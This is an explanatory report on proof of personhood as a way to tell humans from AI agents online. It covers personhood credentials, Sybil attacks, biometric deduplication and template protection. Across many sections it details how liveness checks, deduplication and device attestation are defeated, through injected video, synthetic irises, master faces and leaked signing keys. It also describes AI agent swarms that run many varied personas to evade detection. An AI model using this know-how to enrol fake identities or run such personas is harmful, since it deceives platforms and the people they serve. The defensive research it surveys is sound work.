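# Biometric template protection and proof of personhood as a way to tell humans from AI agents online

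## What proof of personhood is and the argument for it

Proof of personhood is evidence that a real person is behind an online account and is counted only once, without revealing who they are. Researchers first wanted it for online votes and cryptocurrencies, where anyone with a hundred accounts could cast a hundred votes or collect a hundred payouts. It has since become a proposed defence against AI agents, which are programs built on language models that browse, post, fill in forms and hold conversations with little supervision. Several designs use biometrics. A device scans a person's iris, face or palm, a computer checks that they have not enrolled before, and they receive a digital credential to use anonymously. World ID, a prominent example, scans irises. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the project's new tools for banks and for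 vetting AI agents.

### One operator, ten thousand accounts

Suppose a platform allows one account per person but keeps no identity records, and an operator wants an account for each of 10,000 AI agents. The platform sees email addresses, passwords, network addresses and click patterns. It cannot determine from these whether 10,000 people signed up this month or one person did.

Fake personas used to be limited by labour, since a convincing one took up somebody's working day. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) use the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 to illustrate how cost and pace limit an operation that humans run by hand. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent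 identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One adversary could run thousands of such personas. Their variation could help them avoid detection, because detectors of coordinated accounts mostly look for accounts that behave too much alike.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that the components of fully autonomous swarms are already emerging, but that there is no proof yet that such swarms are in wide use. There are firmer numbers for financial fraud. 小金牙 (2026), in *AI正在批量制造“幽灵”* ("AI is mass-producing ghosts"), describes "ghost students" at American colleges, which are accounts under stolen or invented names that log in, hand in coursework and answer the teacher until the student aid arrives. AI now does most of that work. California's community colleges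 received about 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and confirmed 223,000 fake enrolments. This is an account farm, a large stock of accounts under one operator, and it requires neither a political aim nor a very clever swarm.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by controlling many accounts or identities. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which proved discouraging results about networks in which strangers' computers divide up storage or computation.

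If a network requires newcomers to pass a resource-intensive test, such as a hard computation, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass for ρ members, even if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the tests are taken one after another, there is no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass again under a new name. Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because if q vouchers are enough, a group that already holds q identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large network meets.

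Tests of skill work poorly here. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that an AI agent's capabilities can be copied at near-zero marginal cost, so an operator who can pass once can pass any number of times. Testing for a human body works much better because nearly everyone has exactly one, which brings ρ down to 1 for rich and poor alike. The same body also can't pass again under a new name, provided that someone keeps a record of the bodies already tested. Keeping that record again requires Douceur's central authority, along with a store of data about people's bodies.

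### Checks that look similar

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In *Personhood credentials*, the paper from which the current debate starts, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) note that AI systems can now solve many CAPTCHAs, and that human workers were already being paid fractions of a cent per puzzle to solve them for bots. Even a CAPTCHA that no software could solve would show only that a human was present at that moment, and the same human could solve 10,000 of them. A liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, has the same limitation, because someone who passes it for one account can pass it for the next unless the platform also compares the people who pass. X introduced a liveness check for suspect profiles in October 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*.

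Logging in shows that the visitor holds the account's password or key, so one operator with the passwords to 10,000 accounts can log in to all of them.

Identification comes closer to limiting each person to one account, since a platform that records passport numbers can refuse a second account to the same passport. But the platform then knows who every user is. Adler and colleagues object that this collects more information than necessary, and that AI can now fake the usual evidence, a selfie with a matching driving licence. Schroeder and colleagues add that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

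Proof of personhood shows only that someone is a person, and it limits how many accounts each person can verify. An age check has no such limit. Cryptography makes it possible to prove "over 18" and nothing more, but millions of people share that fact, and one adult can prove it for any number of accounts.

Another approach is to detect AI-written text, but this misses accounts that write nothing themselves. Adler and colleagues give the example of a network of AI-run accounts that only reposts what real people have written, choosing posts that suit an agenda.

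### The definition of a personhood credential

Proof of personhood predates the worry about AI agents. In 2017, *Proof-of-Personhood*, by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed gatherings called pseudonym parties. People enter a room, masked if they like, and the doors close. The organisers take one cryptographic key from each attendee and mark each person with an ink stamp so that nobody can register a second key. Attendees can later sign up to an online service with a signature that shows they were at the party without revealing which attendee they are. The signature also produces a tag that is always the same for that person at that service, and the service rejects any tag it has already received.

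Proof of personhood relies on a distinction between identity and personhood, which Ford (2020) draws in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*. Identity separates people by attributes such as name, nationality or wealth, while personhood is what every real human has regardless of those attributes. Ford argues that only personhood should matter for "one person, one vote". In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) say that identifiers must be *unique*, so that no two people share one, and *singular*, so that no person obtains two.

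Adler and colleagues, a group of authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, turned these ideas towards AI in August 2024. A personhood credential, in their definition, is a digital credential by which an issuer certifies that it believes the holder to be a real person who has not received one from it before. Any system that issues them must meet two requirements:

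- **Credential limits.** The issuer aims to give each person at most one credential and checks for this at enrolment. It also makes credentials expire, or has holders re-authenticate regularly, to blunt theft and transfer.
- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** The holder appears at each platform under a pseudonym that exists only there. The issuer cannot trace where the holder goes, and platforms cannot connect one pseudonym with another, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

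The limit applies per issuer, so someone who enrols with three issuers holds three credentials and may end up with three accounts on a platform that accepts all three. Adler and colleagues prefer to allow each person a small, bounded number of credentials, because a single issuer for everyone would hold too much power over who may take part, and unlimited credentials would restrain nobody.

The definition does not require biometrics either. An issuer could rely on passports, tax numbers, or people vouching for each other. Biometrics are attractive because nearly everyone has a finger or an iris to scan, whereas Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Ford argues that biometric systems carry tremendous security and privacy risks and wrongly exclude some people, and prefers pseudonym parties.

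Adler and colleagues rely on two limits of AI systems to keep them out: they could not pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. Their co-author Tobin South said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that "AIs can't turn up at the DMV", the American driver-licensing office. The claim about cryptography is a 2024 judgement about the AI of that year. It needs checking for each scheme in use, for as long as anyone keeps the records that the scheme protects.

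### From scan to account

A biometric version of the system runs in five steps.

1. **Scan.** A sensor captures an image of the iris, face or palm, and the issuer tries to make sure that the image comes from a living person in front of it.
2. **Template.** Software reduces the image to a template, a string of numbers or bits that serves for comparison. Two scans of one eye almost never give identical templates, because the light, the angle and the eyelid differ. The software therefore measures how far apart two templates are and declares a match when the distance falls below a threshold.
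3. **Deduplication.** The issuer compares the new template with those of everyone already enrolled. If one matches, it turns the newcomer away.
4. **Credential.** The newcomer's phone generates a secret and keeps it. The issuer adds a public counterpart of that secret to its list of valid credentials.
5. **Use.** When the person opens an account, the phone proves to the platform that its secret belongs to some entry on the list. It also sends a nullifier, a code that it computes from the secret and the platform's name. A second attempt at the same platform produces the same code, and the platform refuses it. At any other platform the code is different.

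With any threshold in step 2, the software will make some mistakes. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly classifies as matches. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly classifies as non-matches. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

Who suffers from a mistake depends on the kind of comparison. In one-to-one verification, a phone compares a fresh scan with its owner's template, so a false match lets in a stranger and a false non-match locks out the owner. In one-to-many deduplication, an issuer compares a newcomer's scan with the template of everyone enrolled, so a false match turns away an honest newcomer as a duplicate and a false non-match lets a cheat enrol again. Because every comparison could produce an error, an FMR that is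 harmless on a phone can be far too high for an issuer with millions of members.

Steps 4 and 5 use three cryptographic tools. A *cryptographic hash* turns any input into a short string of fixed length. It is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and even the smallest change in the input gives an unrelated output. A *commitment* hides a value from everyone but its maker and prevents the maker from changing it later. The public entry on the issuer's list can be a commitment to the holder's secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is roughly "I know the secret behind one of the entries on this list", and the platform does not learn which entry it is.

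The nullifier can be the hash *H*(*s*, *p*) of a secret *s* and a platform name *p*. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the nullifier was computed this way, or a cheat could make up a new one each time.

### Who might trace a person to an account

A privacy claim about such a system means little unless it specifies who the user is protected from. Five parties could try to link a person's body or name to an account.

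- **The issuer** has scanned the body. It holds the template, or some protected form of it, and the list of credentials, perhaps with the time of each enrolment.
- **The platform** holds the nullifier, the network address and everything the account has ever posted. It can also cheat: Adler and colleagues warn of a platform that asks for a photo of an identity card on the pretext of renewing the credential.
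- **Issuer and platform together** can lay the two sets of records side by side and look for anything that fits, such as an enrolment at 10:02 and a new account at 10:05.
- **A data thief** takes a copy of what either of them stored, and can work on it for years.
- **A state** can order both to hand over their records. It may be the issuer itself, and it may already have a passport photograph of everyone concerned.

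### The argument in five premises

The argument for proof of personhood is that biometric enrolment and anonymous credentials can together limit account farms and agent swarms without leaving a recoverable link between a person and their accounts. It depends on five premises.

1. Only a living person can enrol.
2. Nobody can enrol twice.
3. The enrolled person keeps control of the credential.
4. Platforms cap what each credential may do.
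5. Nobody can trace person to account or account to person.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that an operator who has the credentials of *k* people can get at most *k* × *m* × *c* accounts on a platform that accepts *m* issuers and allows *c* accounts per credential. The operator with 10,000 agents, working alone against a platform that accepts one issuer and allows one account per credential, can therefore get only one account. To give the other 9,999 agents accounts, the operator would need 9,999 more credentials, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard and expensive those are to get.

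The formula also shows why each premise is needed. If software can enrol, or one person can enrol repeatedly, *k* is no longer a number of people. If holders sell their credentials or thieves steal them, *k* is still a number of people, but they are no longer the ones using the accounts. If the platform sets no cap, *c* has no upper limit. A cap on accounts may not be enough by itself, since a single verified account can still cause a nuisance by sending a million messages a day.

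AI can still use the platform under these four premises, because the operator can hand the one permitted account to an agent. Adler and colleagues accept this. They aim to reduce the scale of deception, reasoning that a swindler with one profile does less harm than one with hundreds. Schroeder and colleagues are less enthusiastic. They call proof of humanity "no panacea" because hijackers can take over verified accounts and biometrics bring their own privacy risks, but they still count stronger proof of who or what is behind an account among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive.

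The limit would hold without premise 5, and a platform could impose much the same limit today by demanding everyone's passport. Premise 5 is the reason for using the cryptography, and it is in tension with two of the other premises. To refuse a second enrolment, the issuer must keep some data about every body it has scanned, and a thief could steal that data or a court could order its release. To cancel a stolen credential, the issuer must know which one belonged to the person asking, which it can't know if it has kept no link between people and credentials.

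## An AI agent has no body to scan: what that rules out

An AI agent has no iris, face or palm, and from there it seems a short step to the first premise, that only a living person can enrol. But the argument contains three claims:

- Software has no biometric.
- Software cannot pass as having one.
- Therefore only a living person can enrol.

Software has no biometric, but an issuer receives only the numbers that a camera and a program have computed, and anyone who can supply suitable numbers without a body can enrol without one. Whether lacking a body keeps an AI agent out therefore depends on whether software can pass as having a biometric, which may differ between enrolment systems. Tobin South's remark that AIs can't turn up at the DMV is a good argument when the issuer has an office and a clerk, but an issuer that enrols people through a phone app receives a video stream, which a program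 can send.

Even a perfect check for life would admit a real person who enrols on someone else's behalf.

### Fakes in front of the sensor and behind it

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a screen, a mask or a contact lens with a false iris pattern. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds fake data directly into the system. On a computer, this may require only a virtual camera, a program that other programs treat as a camera although its pictures come from a file or an image generator. In either attack, the fake can show a real person, perhaps from a photograph or an image rebuilt from a stolen template, or someone who has never existed.

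Liveness checks are the usual defence. Passive checks analyse the image without requiring the user to do anything, while active checks require a head turn or a smile. Both look for flaws such as paper texture, screen flicker or a seam at the edge of a false face. An injected video has no paper texture or screen flicker, so the checks can find only the generator's mistakes.

Good face generators are now cheap to run. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) describe how someone with one public photograph and a consumer graphics card can swap faces live during a video call. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which a face animated from a single photograph could get past representative liveness systems.

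### How testers score a liveness check

The standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test presentation attack detection. *Diff-IrisPAD* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) defines two of the standard's error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as fake. Testers compute the APCER separately for each kind of fake because an average can mislead. A detector that stops every printout but no contact lenses may have an acceptable average, even though attackers can get past it by using contact lenses.

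A low APCER can still be too high for an issuer. Suppose a check accepts 1.7 percent of fakes, which is a very good result. An operator who wants accounts for 10,000 agents would need about 588,000 attempts (10,000 ÷ 0.017). That is impractical for someone holding masks up to a camera, but much less so for software that injects video into an app. The calculation also overstates the protection because it treats every attempt as independent, when an attacker who finds a fake that works will make more like it.

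Limiting attempts would help, but the issuer has to decide whose attempts to count. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) present *BioBind*, a design that links biometric enrolment to zero-knowledge proofs. They point out that a system cannot count attempts per person until deduplication has told one person from another, and they leave the limit to staff at the enrolment station.

Firc and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover virtual-camera injection, so a product can score very well under the standard and still accept injected video. Two European specifications, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, put more emphasis on detecting injection, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*.

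### Why deduplication does not catch a synthetic iris

Deduplication detects a person who tries to enrol again, but a newly generated synthetic iris has no earlier entry to match. An operator who gets one past the liveness check can generate a different one for the next enrolment, and the matching software will register the two as different people.

Image generators can already produce such irises. *Synthetic Iris Image Databases and Identity Leakage* (Sawilska and Trokielewicz, 2025) reviews two decades of work on them. In one experiment it describes, Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on 1,757 iris images. They compared every synthetic iris with every training image and found no matches. On average, the synthetic and real iris templates differed in 46% of their bits (a Hamming distance of 0.4622), about as much as templates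 from unrelated eyes.

Generators sometimes copy the people they were trained on. When researchers trained StyleGAN3 on irises, some of its output matched people in the training set almost perfectly, and longer training made the copying worse. But an operator can run a matcher over the output and discard the copies, as researchers already do to protect privacy. Bhuiyan and colleagues started with images of 17 infants, discarded synthetic images that resembled them too closely, and kept 500 new identities. An operator also needs the synthetic irises to differ from each other. Older generators did this poorly, but according to the review, a newer design called iWarpGAN produces diverse identities.

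Making deduplication stricter wouldn't help. A convincing synthetic iris is about as likely to be falsely matched to an existing account as an honest newcomer's iris, so a setting that rejected half the synthetic irises would also reject about half the honest newcomers. Once synthetic enrolment works, the *k* in the formula for the account limit includes every fake iris that was enrolled, and only the liveness check and the capture device can prevent those enrolments.

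### Master faces

Unlike a new face, a master face matches many different people. Earlier master faces worked on outdated face recognition systems but did no better than ordinary photographs on modern ones. Paik, Kim and colleagues revived the idea in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026).

Face templates are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and the templates of real faces are spread unevenly over it. The attacker looks for a few points that together lie within matching distance of as many of these templates as possible, then reconstructs a face image from each point.

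An attacker normally doesn't have the target's software, but many companies rent theirs from a commercial service that anybody can use. The service returns only a similarity score for each pair of images. The attacker arranges the scores in a matrix *S* = *A*ᵀ*A*, where the columns of *A* are the hidden templates, and factors it as *S* = *L*ᵀ*L*. Then *L* = *RA* for some unknown rotation *R*. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the attacker can find the best-placed points without learning the real templates. The queries cost about $100 on Amazon's face comparison service.

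At a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000, thirty master faces matched 0.82 percent of the people in one test set, while thirty ordinary faces matched 0.29 percent. In another set, the figures were 1.04 and 0.33 percent. Across all settings, master faces matched 1.75 to 6.57 times as many people as ordinary faces on Amazon's service, and up to 9.5 times as many on open-source systems. The 9.5-fold increase was from 0.008 to 0.076 percent, so the absolute risk at strict thresholds stays small. Paik and colleagues gave the images to the matching software as files, and a real attacker would still have to pass a liveness check.

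A face match that would let an attacker into an office would get them rejected as a duplicate when enrolling with an issuer. If a set of faces matches a share ρ of people, the chance that it matches at least one of *N* enrolled people is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. With 100 people enrolled, that chance is about 56 percent for the thirty master faces in the first test set and about a quarter for the ordinary ones, which makes a master face a particularly bad choice for enrolling. The risk comes later, when a holder proves by face scan that a credential is theirs and a master face might pass for them. If thirty master faces did get into a new issuer's database, about 8 in 1,000 honest newcomers would match one of them at this threshold and fail to enrol.

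### Recent results for faces

The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems for remote identity checks, as reported in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Only one of the twelve passive systems, from Paravision, met the threshold for APCER, the share of fakes accepted. It accepted 1.7 percent of fakes and rejected under 0.5 percent of genuine users. Three of the six active systems met the threshold, and one of them accepted no fakes but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users. Good products exist, but an issuer that picked a passive system at random would probably get one that missed the threshold.

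*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested ten providers of face-based age checks for European adult websites. Deepfakes got past eight of them, 3D models past seven and video game avatars past four. Snapchat filters got past nine, but a filter needs a live face underneath, so the 3D models and avatars are better evidence about enrolling without a body. One provider asked users to turn their heads, but the testers still got past it. The counts show how many providers each method can get past, but not how often it works. A personhood issuer might also buy a stricter check than an adult website does.

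Firc and colleagues tried a stronger defence, in which users performed a random series of gestures while a detector checked for face-swap errors that movement brings out. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which one of two face-swap tools replaced their face through a virtual camera. The system accepted two of the attacks (2.8 percent) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1 percent). The gestures helped the detector distinguish attacks from genuine sessions. Its score correctly ranked a randomly chosen attack and genuine session with probability 0.878 while the user held still and 0.988 during the gestures.

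But the benefit varied with the gesture and the tool. Asking users to cover part of the face with a hand reduced the score from 0.910 to 0.840 against one tool. The researchers ran that tool with a feature that keeps hands in front of the false face and didn't test it with the feature off, so the cause isn't certain. The error rates are very rough because there were only six volunteers, and a living person drove the false face in every attack. New tools are part of a more general problem. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) reports that face detectors perform significantly worse on attack types and cameras that are new to them.

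### Recent results for irises

Sharma and colleagues measured the same weakness in iris detectors. They trained five detectors on real irises and all but one kind of fake, then tested each on the kind left out. Each rejected fewer than 4 percent of genuine irises in the cases below.

| Kind of fake left out of training | Share of fakes that the five detectors missed |
|---|---|
| Contact lenses | 96–99% |
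| Generated irises | 46–60% |
| Irises of dead people | 35–62% |
| Printed irises | 15–44% |
| Irises on a screen | 10–41% |

They also trained a detector only on real irises, hoping it would flag anything unusual. It caught almost all the irises of dead people but missed 83 percent of the generated ones, and it rejected 11 percent of genuine irises.

Results are much better when a detector's makers know what to expect. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog's detector was 99.99 percent accurate at catching modern patterned contact lenses in the LivDet-Iris 2025 competition. The organisers concluded that the best current detectors can handle such lenses. Irises morphed with deep learning remained difficult to detect, as did the printouts, e-readers and doll's eyes that a payment company expects to encounter. Dermalog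 was the only entrant in the part of the competition where laboratory staff tried to fool a working system.

The figures for generated irises come from software that judges image files. To use such an iris against a sealed scanner, an attacker must put it on paper, a screen, a lens or an artificial eye, which adds traces that a detector can be trained to spot. A file injected directly has no such traces, so a miss rate of around half matters most where the attacker controls the path from the camera to the issuer.

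### What each capture device must be trusted to do

When people enrol by phone, a cheater can use their own camera, so the issuer has to trust that the phone runs the genuine app, that the pictures come from the physical lens, and that no other program has replaced them. Phones can supply some evidence of this through attestation, in which a key held in secure hardware signs a message and a certificate ties that key to a genuine device and app. *I-HITL* (2026) describes such a key in World App, the phone app for World ID. The app can use it to sign requests when a holder presents a credential, but this is optional, so only services that require it get this assurance. An issuer that enrolled people by phone would need a similar signature at enrolment. It would also need a good liveness check, because someone can use a genuine app on an untampered phone to film a screen.

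World's Orb is dedicated hardware for scanning irises. The maker of such a device can choose sensors that a phone lacks and seal the path from the lens to the chip that signs the result, so an injection attack requires breaking into the device. But the issuer must trust the maker and whoever looks after the device to ensure that each signed template comes from the eye in front of the lens, and users must trust that the device keeps no copy. According to Wang and colleagues, a device that keeps images it should have erased may leak a user's template but gives nobody an extra credential, whereas one that derives templates wrongly can create a Sybil identity.

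A staffed station adds a clerk who can see whether a person has walked in, which takes no skill at spotting deepfakes. Clerks can also notice masks, look closely at suspicious eyes and stop repeated attempts, but they can take bribes. By default, BioBind uses a certified device in an attended room.

### If one signing key leaks

The issuer relies on the device's signature as evidence that a template came from a live capture. Anyone who obtains the signing key can sign a made-up string of numbers instead. The attacker doesn't need to fool a sensor or even generate an image, since one method in Sawilska and Trokielewicz's review makes realistic iris templates directly. Each template is new, so it passes deduplication and the issuer grants a credential.

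The damage depends on how soon the issuer notices the leak and how many enrolments it accepts from one device. If it accepts 200 a day and discovers the leak after 30 days, the thief has up to 6,000 credentials. Without a daily cap, there is no upper limit. An issuer could set a much lower cap for each phone than for each station, but attackers can buy as many phones as they like and take them apart at home.

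Once the issuer revokes the key, it can't be used for new enrolments. Cancelling the forged credentials already issued is harder. BioBind has an authority that can revoke devices, but its security argument assumes that attackers don't hold the keys of devices still in service. To cancel forged credentials, an issuer needs a record of which device enrolled which credential. Since it can't tell the forged ones from the honest ones, it must cancel every credential enrolled through that device since the leak and ask the honest holders to enrol again. The record also reduces privacy, because it narrows each holder down to the users of one device.

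### What remains of the premise

When biometrics are captured by phone, an operator can enroll an AI agent that has no body. The operator has to defeat one liveness check and one attestation scheme, and can then repeat the attack with little effort until the issuer notices. Better liveness and attestation products make the attack harder, but the issuer has to keep testing them against new tools for generating fake biometrics.

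With dedicated hardware, the premise holds only if the device can detect fakes its makers have not seen and its key stays secret. Dedicated sensors may well do better than the software in the tests above, but none of those tests tried a fake on an Orb, so they don't show how much better.

The premise that an AI agent has no body to scan holds best at a staffed station. An AI agent cannot walk in, so cheating requires a human accomplice, either a clerk who ignores the fraud or a visitor wearing a false iris. Each false enrolment takes somebody's time and risks a witness, which makes 10,000 of them slow and expensive. Stealing a signing key removes that limit, because the thief can enrol people who don't exist without sending anyone to the station.

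## Why a biometric cannot simply be hashed

For premise 5 to hold, the data that an issuer keeps for deduplication must be useless to a thief. Websites address the same problem with passwords by storing a cryptographic hash of the password, hashing whatever the user types at the next login, and comparing the two. This fails for an iris because two scans of the same eye are never exactly the same, so their hashes don't match.

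Take eight-bit templates and a toy hash: read the bits as a number, square it, and keep the remainder after dividing by 251.

| Scan | Template | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's eye at enrolment | 10110010 (178) | 00111010 (58) |
| Ana's eye a month later | 10110110 (182) | 11110011 (243) |
| A stranger's eye | 00101011 (43) | 01011100 (92) |

Ana's two templates differ in one bit, so a matcher would accept them. Their hashes differ in four bits, as do the hashes of Ana's first scan and the stranger's, so the issuer can no longer tell that Ana has enrolled before. A real hash is far harder to reverse than this one, but it scrambles its input just as thoroughly.

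Longer templates are less likely to match exactly from one scan to the next. If each of 2,000 bits had only a 1 percent chance of flipping between scans, two scans of the same eye would agree on every bit about twice in a billion attempts.

### Three goals for a protected template

The international standard for protecting biometric data is ISO/IEC 24745, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It defines three properties that matter here:

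- **Irreversibility** belongs to the transformation that produces the stored record. Knowledge of the record "cannot be used to determine any information about the generative biometric data", which is the scan or template that went in.
- **Unlinkability** belongs to two or more records. Nobody can link them to each other or to the people they came from.
- **Renewability** is the ability to make several unlinkable records from the same person's scans. Each must still recognise the person and reveal nothing about the original.

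The word "any" makes the first goal very strict, since a record that gives away only someone's sex or age already fails it.

A scheme can meet one goal and fail another. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (Durbet and Lafourcade, 2024) gives the example of a hashed social security number. Nobody can run the hash backwards, but the scheme isn't renewable, because the number is fixed and its owner can't replace a leaked hash with a new one. It isn't unlinkable either, because two agencies that use the same hash store the same string for the same person. Its irreversibility is also limited, because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers and a thief can hash them all.

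An issuer can aim for unlinkability between its database and another issuer's, but not within its own, because deduplication means linking two records of the same person.

### Rebuilding a face from its template

Storing templates instead of images is clearly not secure enough for faces. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (Bienstock, Escudero and colleagues, 2026) reports that some organisations claim storing templates is secure enough.

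In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) trained a network on 70,000 photographs to turn a template of 512 numbers back into a face. They could query the recognition software that made the templates but not look inside it. On a standard test set, 95 percent of the rebuilt faces matched a different photograph of the same person, at a threshold where 0.1 percent of strangers would match. A second recogniser, not used in training, accepted 94 percent. On a harder set, where people's ages vary widely between photographs, the figures fell to about 33 and 25 percent. Part of that fall may be because genuine photographs taken decades apart are also harder to match.

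In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) tested faces rebuilt from templates on four other recognisers. For templates from two ordinary face recognition systems, the average acceptance rates were 77 and 84 percent, at a looser threshold where 1 percent of strangers match. Splitting a template into plain pieces stored on different servers gives limited protection, since Han and colleagues still got about a third of their faces past one recogniser with less than 30 percent of a template's numbers.

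Earlier attempts to reverse iris codes produced images that look quite unlike the original eye but give the right code, so they would still match. A thief who only wants to know whether a particular person has enrolled can find out without reconstructing an image, by computing a template from that person's photograph or iris scan and comparing it with the stored ones.

### Transformations with a key

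*Cancelable biometrics* transforms each template using a key and compares the transformed versions. After a leak, the issuer chooses a new key and enrols people again.

In BioHashing, an early example, the key generates a set of random vectors. For each vector, the software multiplies the template by the vector entry by entry, adds up the products, and stores a 1 if the sum is positive and a 0 if it isn't. Suppose the template is (0.6, −0.2, 0.3) and the first vector is (2, 1, 1). The sum is 1.3, so the bit is 1. A second scan gives (0.58, −0.19, 0.33), whose sum is also 1.3, so the bit is still 1 despite the noise. With a different key, the first vector might be (−1, 1, 1), which gives the original template a sum of −0.5 and a bit of 0.

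The key must stay secret, because anyone who has it knows what each bit measured and can look for a template that would produce the same bits.

To test whether changing the key makes records unlinkable, researchers compare the similarity scores for pairs of records from the same person under different keys with the scores for pairs from different people. *Cancelable Biometric Template Generation Using Random Feature Vector Transformations* (2025) reports considerable overlap between the two sets of scores for its own scheme, so a thief would have trouble telling which records belong to the same person.

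PolyProtect, a newer method for faces, replaces each group of five numbers in the template with a single number:

*p* = *c*₁*v*₁^*e*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂^*e*₂ + … + *c*₅*v*₅^*e*₅

Here the *v*s are the template's numbers. The key consists of the coefficients *c*, whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents *e*, the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. The groups can overlap. A template of 512 numbers shrinks to 103 without overlap and to 508 with the maximum overlap. More overlap improves recognition but generally makes the result easier to invert.

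The choice of five comes from a theorem that no general algebraic formula solves polynomials of degree five or higher. But an attacker doesn't need a formula if a computer can find a good approximation by trial and improvement.

*Towards Protecting Face Embeddings in Mobile Face Verification Scenarios* (2021) introduced PolyProtect, which is meant to protect face embeddings even from an attacker who knows the algorithm and each user's key. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) explains that this "full disclosure" threat model is realistic for aid agencies because someone may steal the device that holds both the records and the secrets.

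Under that model, the original method was weaker than it had seemed. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, changed the distance measure that the attacking program tries to minimise and found that the program inverted templates more easily. To counter this, their algorithm for choosing keys draws a random key, protects a template with it, attacks the result, and keeps the key only if the attack fails.

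### One PolyProtect key for everyone

Keys that differ from person to person don't work for deduplication, because a cheat can enrol again under a new key. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, found that two records of the same face under different keys failed to match about 90 percent of the time. They then asked whether one key could protect everybody.

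With random system-wide keys, the attack succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the face set and recogniser. An attack counted as successful if the recovered template would match the original at a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1 percent. The success rate fell to between 0.5 and 3.4 percent with keys selected using individual faces. It was between 0.1 and 1.1 percent with keys selected using random numbers, so an issuer could choose its key before enrolling anyone. The third selection method, which assembled keys from parts of successful ones, was the weakest and let the attack succeed in up to 10.1 percent of cases. Recognition was somewhat less accurate with selected keys than with random ones.

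Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues conclude that irreversible templates with a system-wide key are possible. This conclusion is too strong if "irreversible" has the standard's meaning. The algorithm selects keys that defeat one attacking program, and the experiments test the templates against that same program. The low figures show that a good key for one face also works for others, but they are little evidence of resistance to a different attack, and the 2021 version also looked safe until someone tried a better program.

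An attacker could also train a network to rebuild faces from protected templates. Han and colleagues tried this on PolyProtect templates with a separate key for each person, and between 6 and 50 percent of the rebuilt faces got past the four recognisers. When they attacked MLP-Hash, another keyed method, with the same key for everyone, 55 to 82 percent got through. MLP-Hash is a different transformation, so this doesn't prove that PolyProtect with a well-chosen shared key would fail, but an issuer should want that setup tested before relying on it.

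A shared key also lets anyone who knows it transform a photograph of Ana as the issuer would and search the stored records for a match. This is true whichever key the issuer chooses, so the key must stay secret even if nobody can invert the transformation.

### Hashes that tolerate noise

A *locality-sensitive hash*, such as BioHashing with a public key, gives similar outputs for similar inputs, which a cryptographic hash is designed not to do. Because the outputs preserve similarity, they can be matched, but they are also still a kind of template. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that use the preserved similarities to compromise templates or link records.

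Bienstock and colleagues at JPMorganChase combine both kinds of hash. A locality-sensitive hash turns a face into 4,096 bits. The system then takes 250,000 different selections of those bits, using the same positions for everyone, and stores a cryptographic hash of each selection. At the next scan, it repeats the process and counts how many hashes match the stored ones.

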